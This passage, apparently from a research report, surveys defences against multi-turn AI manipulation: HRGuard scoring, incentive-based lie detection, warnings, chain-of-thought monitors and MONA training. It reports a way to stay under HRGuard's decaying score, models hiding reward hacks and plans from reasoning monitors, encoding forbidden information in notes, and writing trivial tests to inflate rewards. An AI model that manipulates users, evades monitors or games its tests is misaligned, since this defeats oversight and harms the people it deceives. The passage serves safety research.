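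The experiment didn't test the opening notice without the tags, so we can't tell how much the tags contributed. No participant talked to an honest agent, so we also don't know whether DISARM would put people off good advice, a risk that would be greater if a poor classifier supplied the tags.

Users questioned the agent's motives in only 4.6% of their messages and offered no resistance in 40.5%. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards its goal (a correlation of 0.28), but that may be because people who are easier to persuade argue less.

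### A running score for relationship manipulation

HRGuard is a filter for a different problem, in which a user asks an AI assistant for help in manipulating someone else, such as a romantic partner. At each turn, a language model looks for a list of warning signs, and the filter adds up their weights:

r_t = Σ w_k z_{t,k}.

Here z_{t,k} records whether, or how strongly, sign k appears at turn t, and w_k is its weight. Financial grooming and a false identity are worth 5 points each. Isolating the target from friends or moving the conversation to another platform is worth 3, while a refusal by the assistant subtracts 4. The filter also keeps a running score,

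c_t = max(0, 0.85c_{t−1} + r_t).

It stops the conversation if a single turn scores at least 5, if the running score reaches 6, or if certain severe signs appear.

The running score resembles the CUSUM test, except that old evidence fades by 15% per turn. Four consecutive turns worth 2 points each raise the score to 2, 3.7, 5.1 and 6.4, so the filter intervenes on the fourth turn. A patient user can use this fading to avoid the filter. If a sign worth 3 points appears every fifth turn, with nothing suspicious in between, the score never rises above 5.4.

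The researchers tested HRGuard on 1,000 dialogues, each with five user messages fixed in advance. In half, the user wants to manipulate someone, and in the other half, the user fears being a victim and wants advice. Eight models played the assistant, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results.

| Defence | Would-be manipulators who got harmful help | Possible victims who got protective advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
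| None | 79% | 86% |
| General safety instruction | 53% | 93% |
| HRGuard on the user's requests | 13% | 86% |
| HRGuard on the assistant's replies | 10% | 86% |
| HRGuard on both | 0% | 86% |

These averages don't show that each check failed on one model. The check on requests barely worked for Llama-3.1-8B, which still helped 73% of the manipulators, and the check on replies did nothing for Qwen2.5-14B, which helped 80%.

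The researchers also told HRGuard which users were possible victims, information that a real filter would lack, and it left those users' conversations alone. Without that information, it wrongly blocked 5.2% of victims with one model and 7.6% with another, though it caught as many manipulators as before. Even so, it did much better than general-purpose filters. On four of the models, the assistant gave harmful help in 41% of all dialogues with no defence, 27% with Llama Guard and 2% with HRGuard's check on replies.

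The labelling problem affects these results too. Across all eight models, the share of undefended dialogues labelled as containing harmful help was 41% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and about 9% with Qwen2.5-7B. A third judge, Llama-3.2-3B, rated several defended conditions as more harmful than the undefended ones.

Scripted conversations also leave the running score largely untested, because a single turn usually triggered HRGuard, on average at about the second turn. A scripted user doesn't rephrase a request after a refusal or come back a week later, and every scripted manipulator asks for a plan by the fifth message. The benchmark also contains no ordinary conversations, so it can't measure how often HRGuard would interrupt them.

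This approach is also harder to apply to a chatbot that manipulates its own user. HRGuard's users reveal their aims by asking for help with them, but the bank chatbot in the opening example never had to ask for help selling the annuity. A monitor would have to find the warning signs in its advice alone.

### Detecting lies from what they would gain

A proposal's likely gains and losses may be a better sign of deception than its wording. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Should I Trust You?* by applying Cicero's value model to *Diplomacy* games between people. They had better labels than most researchers because the players had marked their own lies.

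A program first extracts the proposal from a message, meaning the move the sender wants from the receiver and the move the sender promises in return. The value model then supplies three quantities. Let i be the receiver and j the sender. Let â be a player's proposed move, a the move that player would otherwise make, and u that player's expected score.

- Bait is u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j), the receiver's gain from accepting if the sender keeps the promise.
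- Switch is u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j), the receiver's loss if the sender breaks it.
- Edge is u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j), the sender's gain when the receiver accepts and the sender breaks the promise.

In an invented example, Austria asks Italy to move an army away from their shared border and promises to support it elsewhere. Italy expects 0.20 of the final score if it stays and 0.24 if it moves and Austria helps, so the bait is 0.04. If Italy moves and Austria attacks instead, Italy expects only 0.15, so the switch is the 0.09 drop from 0.24. Austria expects 0.10 from attacking a defended border and 0.16 from attacking an empty one, so its edge is 0.06. Italy should be suspicious because the offer is attractive, accepting it is dangerous, and Austria would profit from breaking its promise.

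A small neural network uses these three numbers and the text of the message to classify the message as a lie or not. The main test used 1,000 messages, of which 80 were lies. For comparison, Wongkamjan and colleagues gave the message, the board position and the moves Cicero predicted for the sender to Llama 3.1 8B, a small general language model.

| Detector | Recall (share of lies caught) | Precision (share of flags that were lies) |
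| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentives and text | 23.8% | 95.0% |
| Incentives and text, with proposals corrected by hand | 30.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama, asked whether the message was deceptive | 55.1% | 9.5% |
| Llama, comparing promises with predicted moves | 6.5% | 14.7% |

The incentive-based detector caught 19 lies and raised one false alarm. When asked directly, Llama caught about 44 lies but also flagged 412 honest messages. Of the messages it flagged, 9.5% were lies, which is hardly better than flagging at random, since 8% of all messages were lies. Llama often treated any difference from Cicero's predicted moves as a sign of deception, although a player usually has several reasonable moves. A current model would probably do better.

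The 95% precision comes from only 20 flagged messages. In a larger collection of games without lie labels, human reviewers compared the messages the detector flagged with the moves that followed and judged 72.7% of those messages deceptive. If one message in 10,000 were a lie, about 2% of the detector's flags would be correct.

Of the 61 lies the detector missed, 41 contained no proposal that the program could extract. This is a serious weakness against a patient manipulator, whose early messages may build trust without proposing anything. The value model also compares moves on the current turn, so the detector may catch the offer that leads to a betrayal but has little chance of catching the preparation for it.

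The method works in *Diplomacy* because the game has a score and a list of legal moves, and Meta could train a value model on a huge number of simulated games. Nobody has a comparable model for a retired woman's savings. An annuity's value to her depends on how long she lives, whether she needs care and how much she dislikes risk.

Her bank does know some of the stakes. Suppose the annuity costs £50,000, earns the bank £1,500 in commission and carries a £4,000 charge for early withdrawal. The commission roughly measures the edge, and the charge is part of what she could lose. A monitor could select conversations in which the chatbot recommended the annuity without mentioning the charge. A person could then review them, since the recommendation might still be good advice. There are no comparable figures for a chatbot that tries to change someone's politics or win their affection.

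### Warnings that need no detector

A warning can protect people even if no monitor can identify the manipulative messages, so it can still help when the influence is spread over many turns, but its content matters. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that this information made no practical difference in the British experiment with the campaign chatbot. Support for the chatbot's policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with one. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

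A third group saw the same label and a summary of what the chatbot was trying to do. The summary quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would promote and the order to hide its persuasive goal. Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group. These participants didn't cut the conversation short, and they reported mentally arguing back more.

This disclosure works only if someone knows the aim and admits it. A dishonest operator could lie, and a model that learned to manipulate during training may have no instruction that states the aim. A general warning does not depend on anyone disclosing the aim.

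Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a general warning that language models can sound confident, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%).

"About half" is a rough figure. Warnings reduced the shift in people's views by about 2 points out of 100, which is about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift among people who weren't warned. The two results differ because Orchinik and Rand averaged percentages and points separately over 32 comparisons. Some of the 8.4 points may also not reflect persuasion, because the model usually argued against people's initial views, and strong opinions tend to look more moderate when people report them a second time.

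In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for. This made no detectable difference, with reductions of 3.5 points for the specific warning and 3.2 for the general one. The British result is compatible with this, because its plain label didn't mention persuasion. People may mainly need to know that a chatbot could be trying to influence them.

The warnings lowered general trust in AI by 0.8 points, but this may be chance, since the interval runs from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. The small change is reassuring, but neither experiment tested whether people became less willing to follow sound advice from an honest chatbot. The conversations were also short, and a warning given at the start of eight weeks of conversation might wear off long before the chatbot made any request.

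### What a provider could keep between sessions

A provider could track risk across sessions while storing very little data. CUSUM and HRGuard need only the previous score and the new turn, so a provider could keep one number per account and delete the text. Comparing a chatbot's early messages with its recent ones would require storing two running averages and two message counts.

But numbers alone can't reveal a contradiction, so the provider would also have to keep a list of the chatbot's promises and claims from one session to the next. The list could also record what the user had revealed and how the chatbot later used it. In the bank example, this would connect the customer's fear of care costs in the first conversation with a sales pitch in the fifth. The list would be valuable evidence of manipulation, but a scammer who stole it would learn what frightens each customer.

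Even a single score poses some privacy risk. A high score might mark someone as easy to manipulate or, with a filter like HRGuard, as a likely abuser. The classifiers that produce these scores make many mistakes, and users may never learn that the record exists.

A provider could intrude less on privacy by keeping statistics on the model instead of its users, such as how often each version recommends the annuity. A sudden rise after an update would be worth investigating. These totals would probably not reveal a model that manipulated only a few selected people. Time limits on records involve a similar trade-off, since a provider that deletes everything after 30 days can't compare the first week of a relationship with the eighth.

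The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) lists privacy-preserving logging as one way a provider might monitor a model after release. It doesn't specify how long to keep the logs or whether to link sessions from the same person.

### Do official tests go beyond one conversation?

Several AI companies publish frameworks describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they would respond. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It refers to change "over the course of interactions with the model", which could include many conversations, but it doesn't specify how many interactions or over what period. Google calls the threshold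 exploratory.

The company's published tests are narrower than that wording allows. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a procedure that measures people's attitudes before they interact with a model, and their attitudes and behaviour afterwards. This can show what a model achieves in one sitting, but it can't detect trust that a model builds over weeks and uses later.

The EU code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers must always consider. It mentions greater powers of persuasion and deception, "particularly through multi-turn interactions", and influence that people can't reasonably detect. It also lists manipulation and long-horizon planning as separate capabilities that may create risk, but doesn't call for providers to test the two together. The code is optional because providers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's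 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The code sets no minimum number of turns or sessions for a manipulation test. It requires tests to match the way people are expected to use the model, which is a good reason to run longer tests of companion chatbots that people talk to for months. But its guidance on timing could encourage shorter tests, because it gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. That is half as long as users spent with Kalla's covert chatbot.

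## Monitors that read the model's reasoning, and training that limits planning

The bank chatbot's messages don't reveal why it asked about its customer's worries, but its written reasoning might. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that overseers can check AI models' written reasoning for an intent to misbehave. It also warns that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may not remain possible.

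If the general case is right, planning could make manipulation easier to catch. An agent with a plan for fifty messages has to keep the plan somewhere, and if it writes the plan down, a monitor can learn from one reading what the agent is hiding across all fifty messages.

The earlier scoring model gives a rough estimate of how much reading the agent's reasoning helps. When an agent spread its manipulation over 16 messages, a monitor that added up the message scores caught it 13% of the time. Suppose the agent also reasons in writing before each message and states its aim there one time in ten, plainly enough to score 4 where innocent reasoning averages 0. A monitor that flags one innocent piece of reasoning in 1,000 would catch this agent about 75% of the time, while flagging only 1.6% of innocent conversations. Detection improves with each extra turn because the agent may state its aim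 there. But the calculation treats the 16 pieces of reasoning as independent, and a model that has learned to leave its aim out may do so every time.

### Where a plan survives between messages

A model can continue a plan across turns even if the operator discards its reasoning after each reply, because it can work out much the same plan again from its instructions and the conversation. Cicero recomputed its intent after every message, and an agreed attack persisted from one turn to the next because it was in the chat log. Replanning gives a reasoning monitor a new chance to detect the plan at each turn, provided the model plans in writing.

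Between sessions, the plan must be stored somewhere more lasting, such as the operator's instructions or a file of notes. The romance-baiting agent relied on daily agendas and summaries of earlier chats. Anyone who read the agendas would have found the scheme without reading any of the messages to the volunteers. A model's own notes may reveal less. For example, "Worried about care costs, usually asks her son" would be a fair summary of the bank customer whether the chatbot meant to help her or to sell her something.

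When a model manipulates out of habits learned in training, its reasoning contains even less for a monitor to read. For example, a model that was rewarded for thousands of sales and learned to ask about fears first might write only that asking a customer about her worries seemed helpful.

### How much can a model do without writing?

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

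One such property is a model's need to write out its working on hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could manage only problems estimated to take about 6 minutes.

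The bank chatbot's scheme is much simpler than a 40-minute maths problem, and an experienced salesman could probably think of it in a minute or two. If skill at doing mathematics without writing out the steps carries over to planning conversations, current models don't need to write down a scheme like that. A campaign that lasts several weeks and changes tactics whenever the target hesitates is more likely to need written reasoning. But nobody knows how well the skill carries over, and persuasion, unlike mathematics, requires guesses about a person.

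Ordinary progress seems to be driving the trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing when they have lower perplexity, meaning they predict text more accurately, after the first stage of training. Developers pursue lower perplexity because it makes models more capable in general. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link and asks all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models.

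*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that monitoring a model's reasoning works better than monitoring its actions alone, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. This is the best support for the idea that planning exposes a manipulator, since an agent that has to think at length about its target produces more text to inspect. An agent that needs only a short, simple plan benefits less from planning but also reveals less.

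### Does the writing match the plan?

A model might reason in writing and still leave out the part a monitor needs to see. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning contained, and called this good news for monitoring. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more training after the first stage reduced it. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control, so the earlier result about further training doesn't hold for every kind of training.

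AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still have trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words, which again helps a monitor catch plans that need long reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute tested only explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether a monitor is watching. That could protect users if the monitor is always on, but it makes tests a poorer guide to what a model does unobserved.

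Training can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning a less accurate account of its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers didn't want) mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its reward hacks at the start of training and 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

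Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, so an overseer who counted only those would have seen a slight improvement, even though the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

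This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a similar Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the misplaced penalty is the likely cause. A company that punished a chatbot for writing about a customer's fears could get the same result, a chatbot that mentions the tactic less without using it any less.

The damage may be limited. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a similar accident at OpenAI and argues that the affected model's reasoning would probably still reveal any attempt to take damaging actions. The reviewers worry more that the training hid evidence of bad goals that researchers would otherwise have noticed. Their reassurance may not extend to manipulation, because a manipulative message may look like good advice and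 so be harder to recognise than many damaging actions.

None of this work measured manipulation of people. AISI studied agents carrying out tasks, and Google's accident involved shortcuts on training problems. Google does assess harmful manipulation in the same safety report, but it treats it as a form of misuse and covers it in a separate chapter from the model's alignment.

A monitor for manipulation would also have to distinguish it from honest persuasion, a problem that doesn't arise with a forbidden action. Honest advisers think about how to persuade people too, so a plan like "Ask what worries her, then suggest something suitable" could come from a good adviser or a manipulative one. A decision to keep quiet about the withdrawal charge would be much stronger evidence of manipulation, if the model wrote it down.

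### Reading persuasion from activations

A plan that never reaches the page might still leave traces in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, used activations to follow persuasion turn by turn. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. With two possible outcomes, such a probe amounts to

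p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations after the model has read the conversation so far, and p is the estimated probability that the persuader succeeds. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. It took only about 100 conversations of each kind, all of them written by GPT-4o.

In conversations between language models, the probe separated successes from failures perfectly at the second-to-last turn (an AUROC of 1), but it did badly for most of the conversation before that. In conversations where one person asked another to give to charity, which averaged 20 turns, its accuracy was highest between turns 8 and 12. Most of these charity conversations were successes, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 generate more failures for the test, which may have made successes and failures easier to tell apart.

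In both sets, the probe's accuracy peaked when the target usually announced a decision. The simulated targets stayed skeptical until the last turn or two, while the human targets tended to say around the middle of the conversation whether they would donate. The probe seems mainly to detect a "yes" once someone has said it, which in the bank example would be about when the customer signs. The probe was also easily misled by politeness. In one failed attempt, a friendly goodbye pushed the estimated chance of success back up.

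Jaipersaud and colleagues' probe read the activations of Llama-3.2-3b, a small model that was given the finished conversations but had taken no part in them. The probe therefore couldn't detect any aim of the persuader's that didn't show in the conversation. It was in effect a conversation-level monitor that needed little compute. Asking the small model for its judgement produced peaks at nearly the same turns, so the main benefit of using activations was speed.

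Another probe sorted the persuader's appeals into logic, emotion and credibility. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly on these labels, with a kappa of 0.33, so Jaipersaud and colleagues checked the probe against the labels of a different model. Agreement between the probe and that model is little evidence that either is right. The three categories also don't distinguish the foot-in-the-door technique, which is closer to what a patient manipulator would use. The researchers suggest deception and manipulation as subjects for future probes. A more relevant test would check the persuader's own activations for a hidden aim before the target has agreed to anything.

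### Training that doesn't reward long plans

A developer could stop crediting early messages with later rewards, rather than look for long plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a way to do this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training scores each action on its own, and an overseer judges the action's likely long-term effects.

In symbols, the model learns to choose the action a in situation s with the highest value of

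r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The formula leaves out later rewards, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to zero. The overseer can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, but must not base this estimate on what happened next.

In the earlier signature example, asking at once was worth 0.20. Under MONA, the friendly messages earn the overseer's approval but no credit for the signature that follows. The agent therefore learns to be patient if the overseer values a friendly message at 0.30, but asks at once if the value is 0.10, however well patience would have worked.

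A chatbot trained with MONA could still ask a bank customer about their worries, because an overseer might well approve the question. Ordinary training would reward sales, so over thousands of conversations it would favour whichever wording uncovered the most useful fears. MONA stops sales from shaping the question, even if the overseer never notices that fears help to sell annuities.

If a signature counts as an immediate reward, MONA still reinforces whatever final sales message gets it, including one that omits the withdrawal charge. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method can't fix undesirable behaviour that is rewarded within one step, such as chatbots telling users what they already believe. They also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence its current approval, for instance by making a human overseer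 think that an action will turn out well.

### Tests that were too easy

One of the experiments shows how ordinary training can teach a model to exploit a later reward. A model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote test cases (sample inputs with expected outputs) and earned a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned a second reward that depended partly on its own tests. The first reward did not depend on how thoroughly the tests covered the problem.

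As an invented example, suppose the program has to say whether a number is prime. The model could choose 3, 7 and 11 as its tests and correctly give "yes" as the answer to each. A program that always says "yes" would then pass every test. Suppose correct tests earn 1 point, and the program earns up to 1 more for the share of tests it passes. If the model's honest attempt would pass 60% of a more varied set, the easy tests earn 2 points in total and the varied ones 1.6, so ordinary training favours the easy tests. With MONA, the program's score doesn't affect the choice of tests. If the overseer adds 0.5 for varied tests and 0.1 for easy ones, the varied tests earn 1.5 points and the easy ones 1.1.

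In the experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a model with each method ten times, using different random seeds. Ordinary training produced a model that wrote trivial tests, earned high rewards and did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned lower rewards during training but did much better on those good tests.

In a second experiment, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its working notes for references to the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to pass that information along in the notes without the monitor catching it, but MONA did not. A reward for later results can therefore teach a model to write misleading notes even if nobody accidentally penalises the notes themselves during training.

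Both of these experiments had only two steps, and the other, longer experiments took place in a toy world of blocks on a grid. None involved persuading a person, so they offer little evidence about a fifty-message conversation.

### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would have marked it down. The researchers found that improving the overseer's foresight improved the agent, and that even rough foresight could work well. Still, they don't recommend the method for today's systems, because they think current models could do too little harm to justify the loss in performance. They present MONA as preparation for much more capable models.

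In a model trained to persuade, part of this loss would be welcome, because an unexpected strategy that works on people may exploit them. But a tutoring model trained with MONA would face the same restriction. It couldn't learn directly from which of its explanations helped pupils pass an exam weeks later, because under MONA, approval can't depend on real outcomes. When the researchers let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step hacking could return. A company that sells annuities would have even less reason than a tutoring company to give up feedback from outcomes voluntarily.

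### Plans formed at run time

MONA changes what a model learns in training, but a model can make long plans without being rewarded for them. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. They say MONA doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid multi-step hacks, which it might pursue because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

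Training a model with MONA would not prevent a bank from instructing it to sell as many annuities as possible over a customer's next five visits. The model could then plan a sequence of messages before sending the first. The biased financial adviser had such instructions in its prompt, and the romance-baiting agent had its daily agenda. MONA also would not prevent an operator from adding a search like the rollouts in the early negotiation experiments, which simulated conversations without changing the trained network.

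These are also the plans a reasoning monitor is most likely to find, because the instructions, the agenda and the simulated conversations all exist as text. The habits MONA is meant to prevent may leave no text, so an operator has good reason to use both MONA and a monitor.

The two methods could interfere with each other, however. MONA lets the overseer ask the model why an action is a good idea before deciding whether to approve it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely, presumably because the model learns to write explanations that win approval. If the overseer also graded the model's private reasoning, training would put pressure on that reasoning, as Google's misplaced penalty did, and the model might learn to stop mentioning its plans there.
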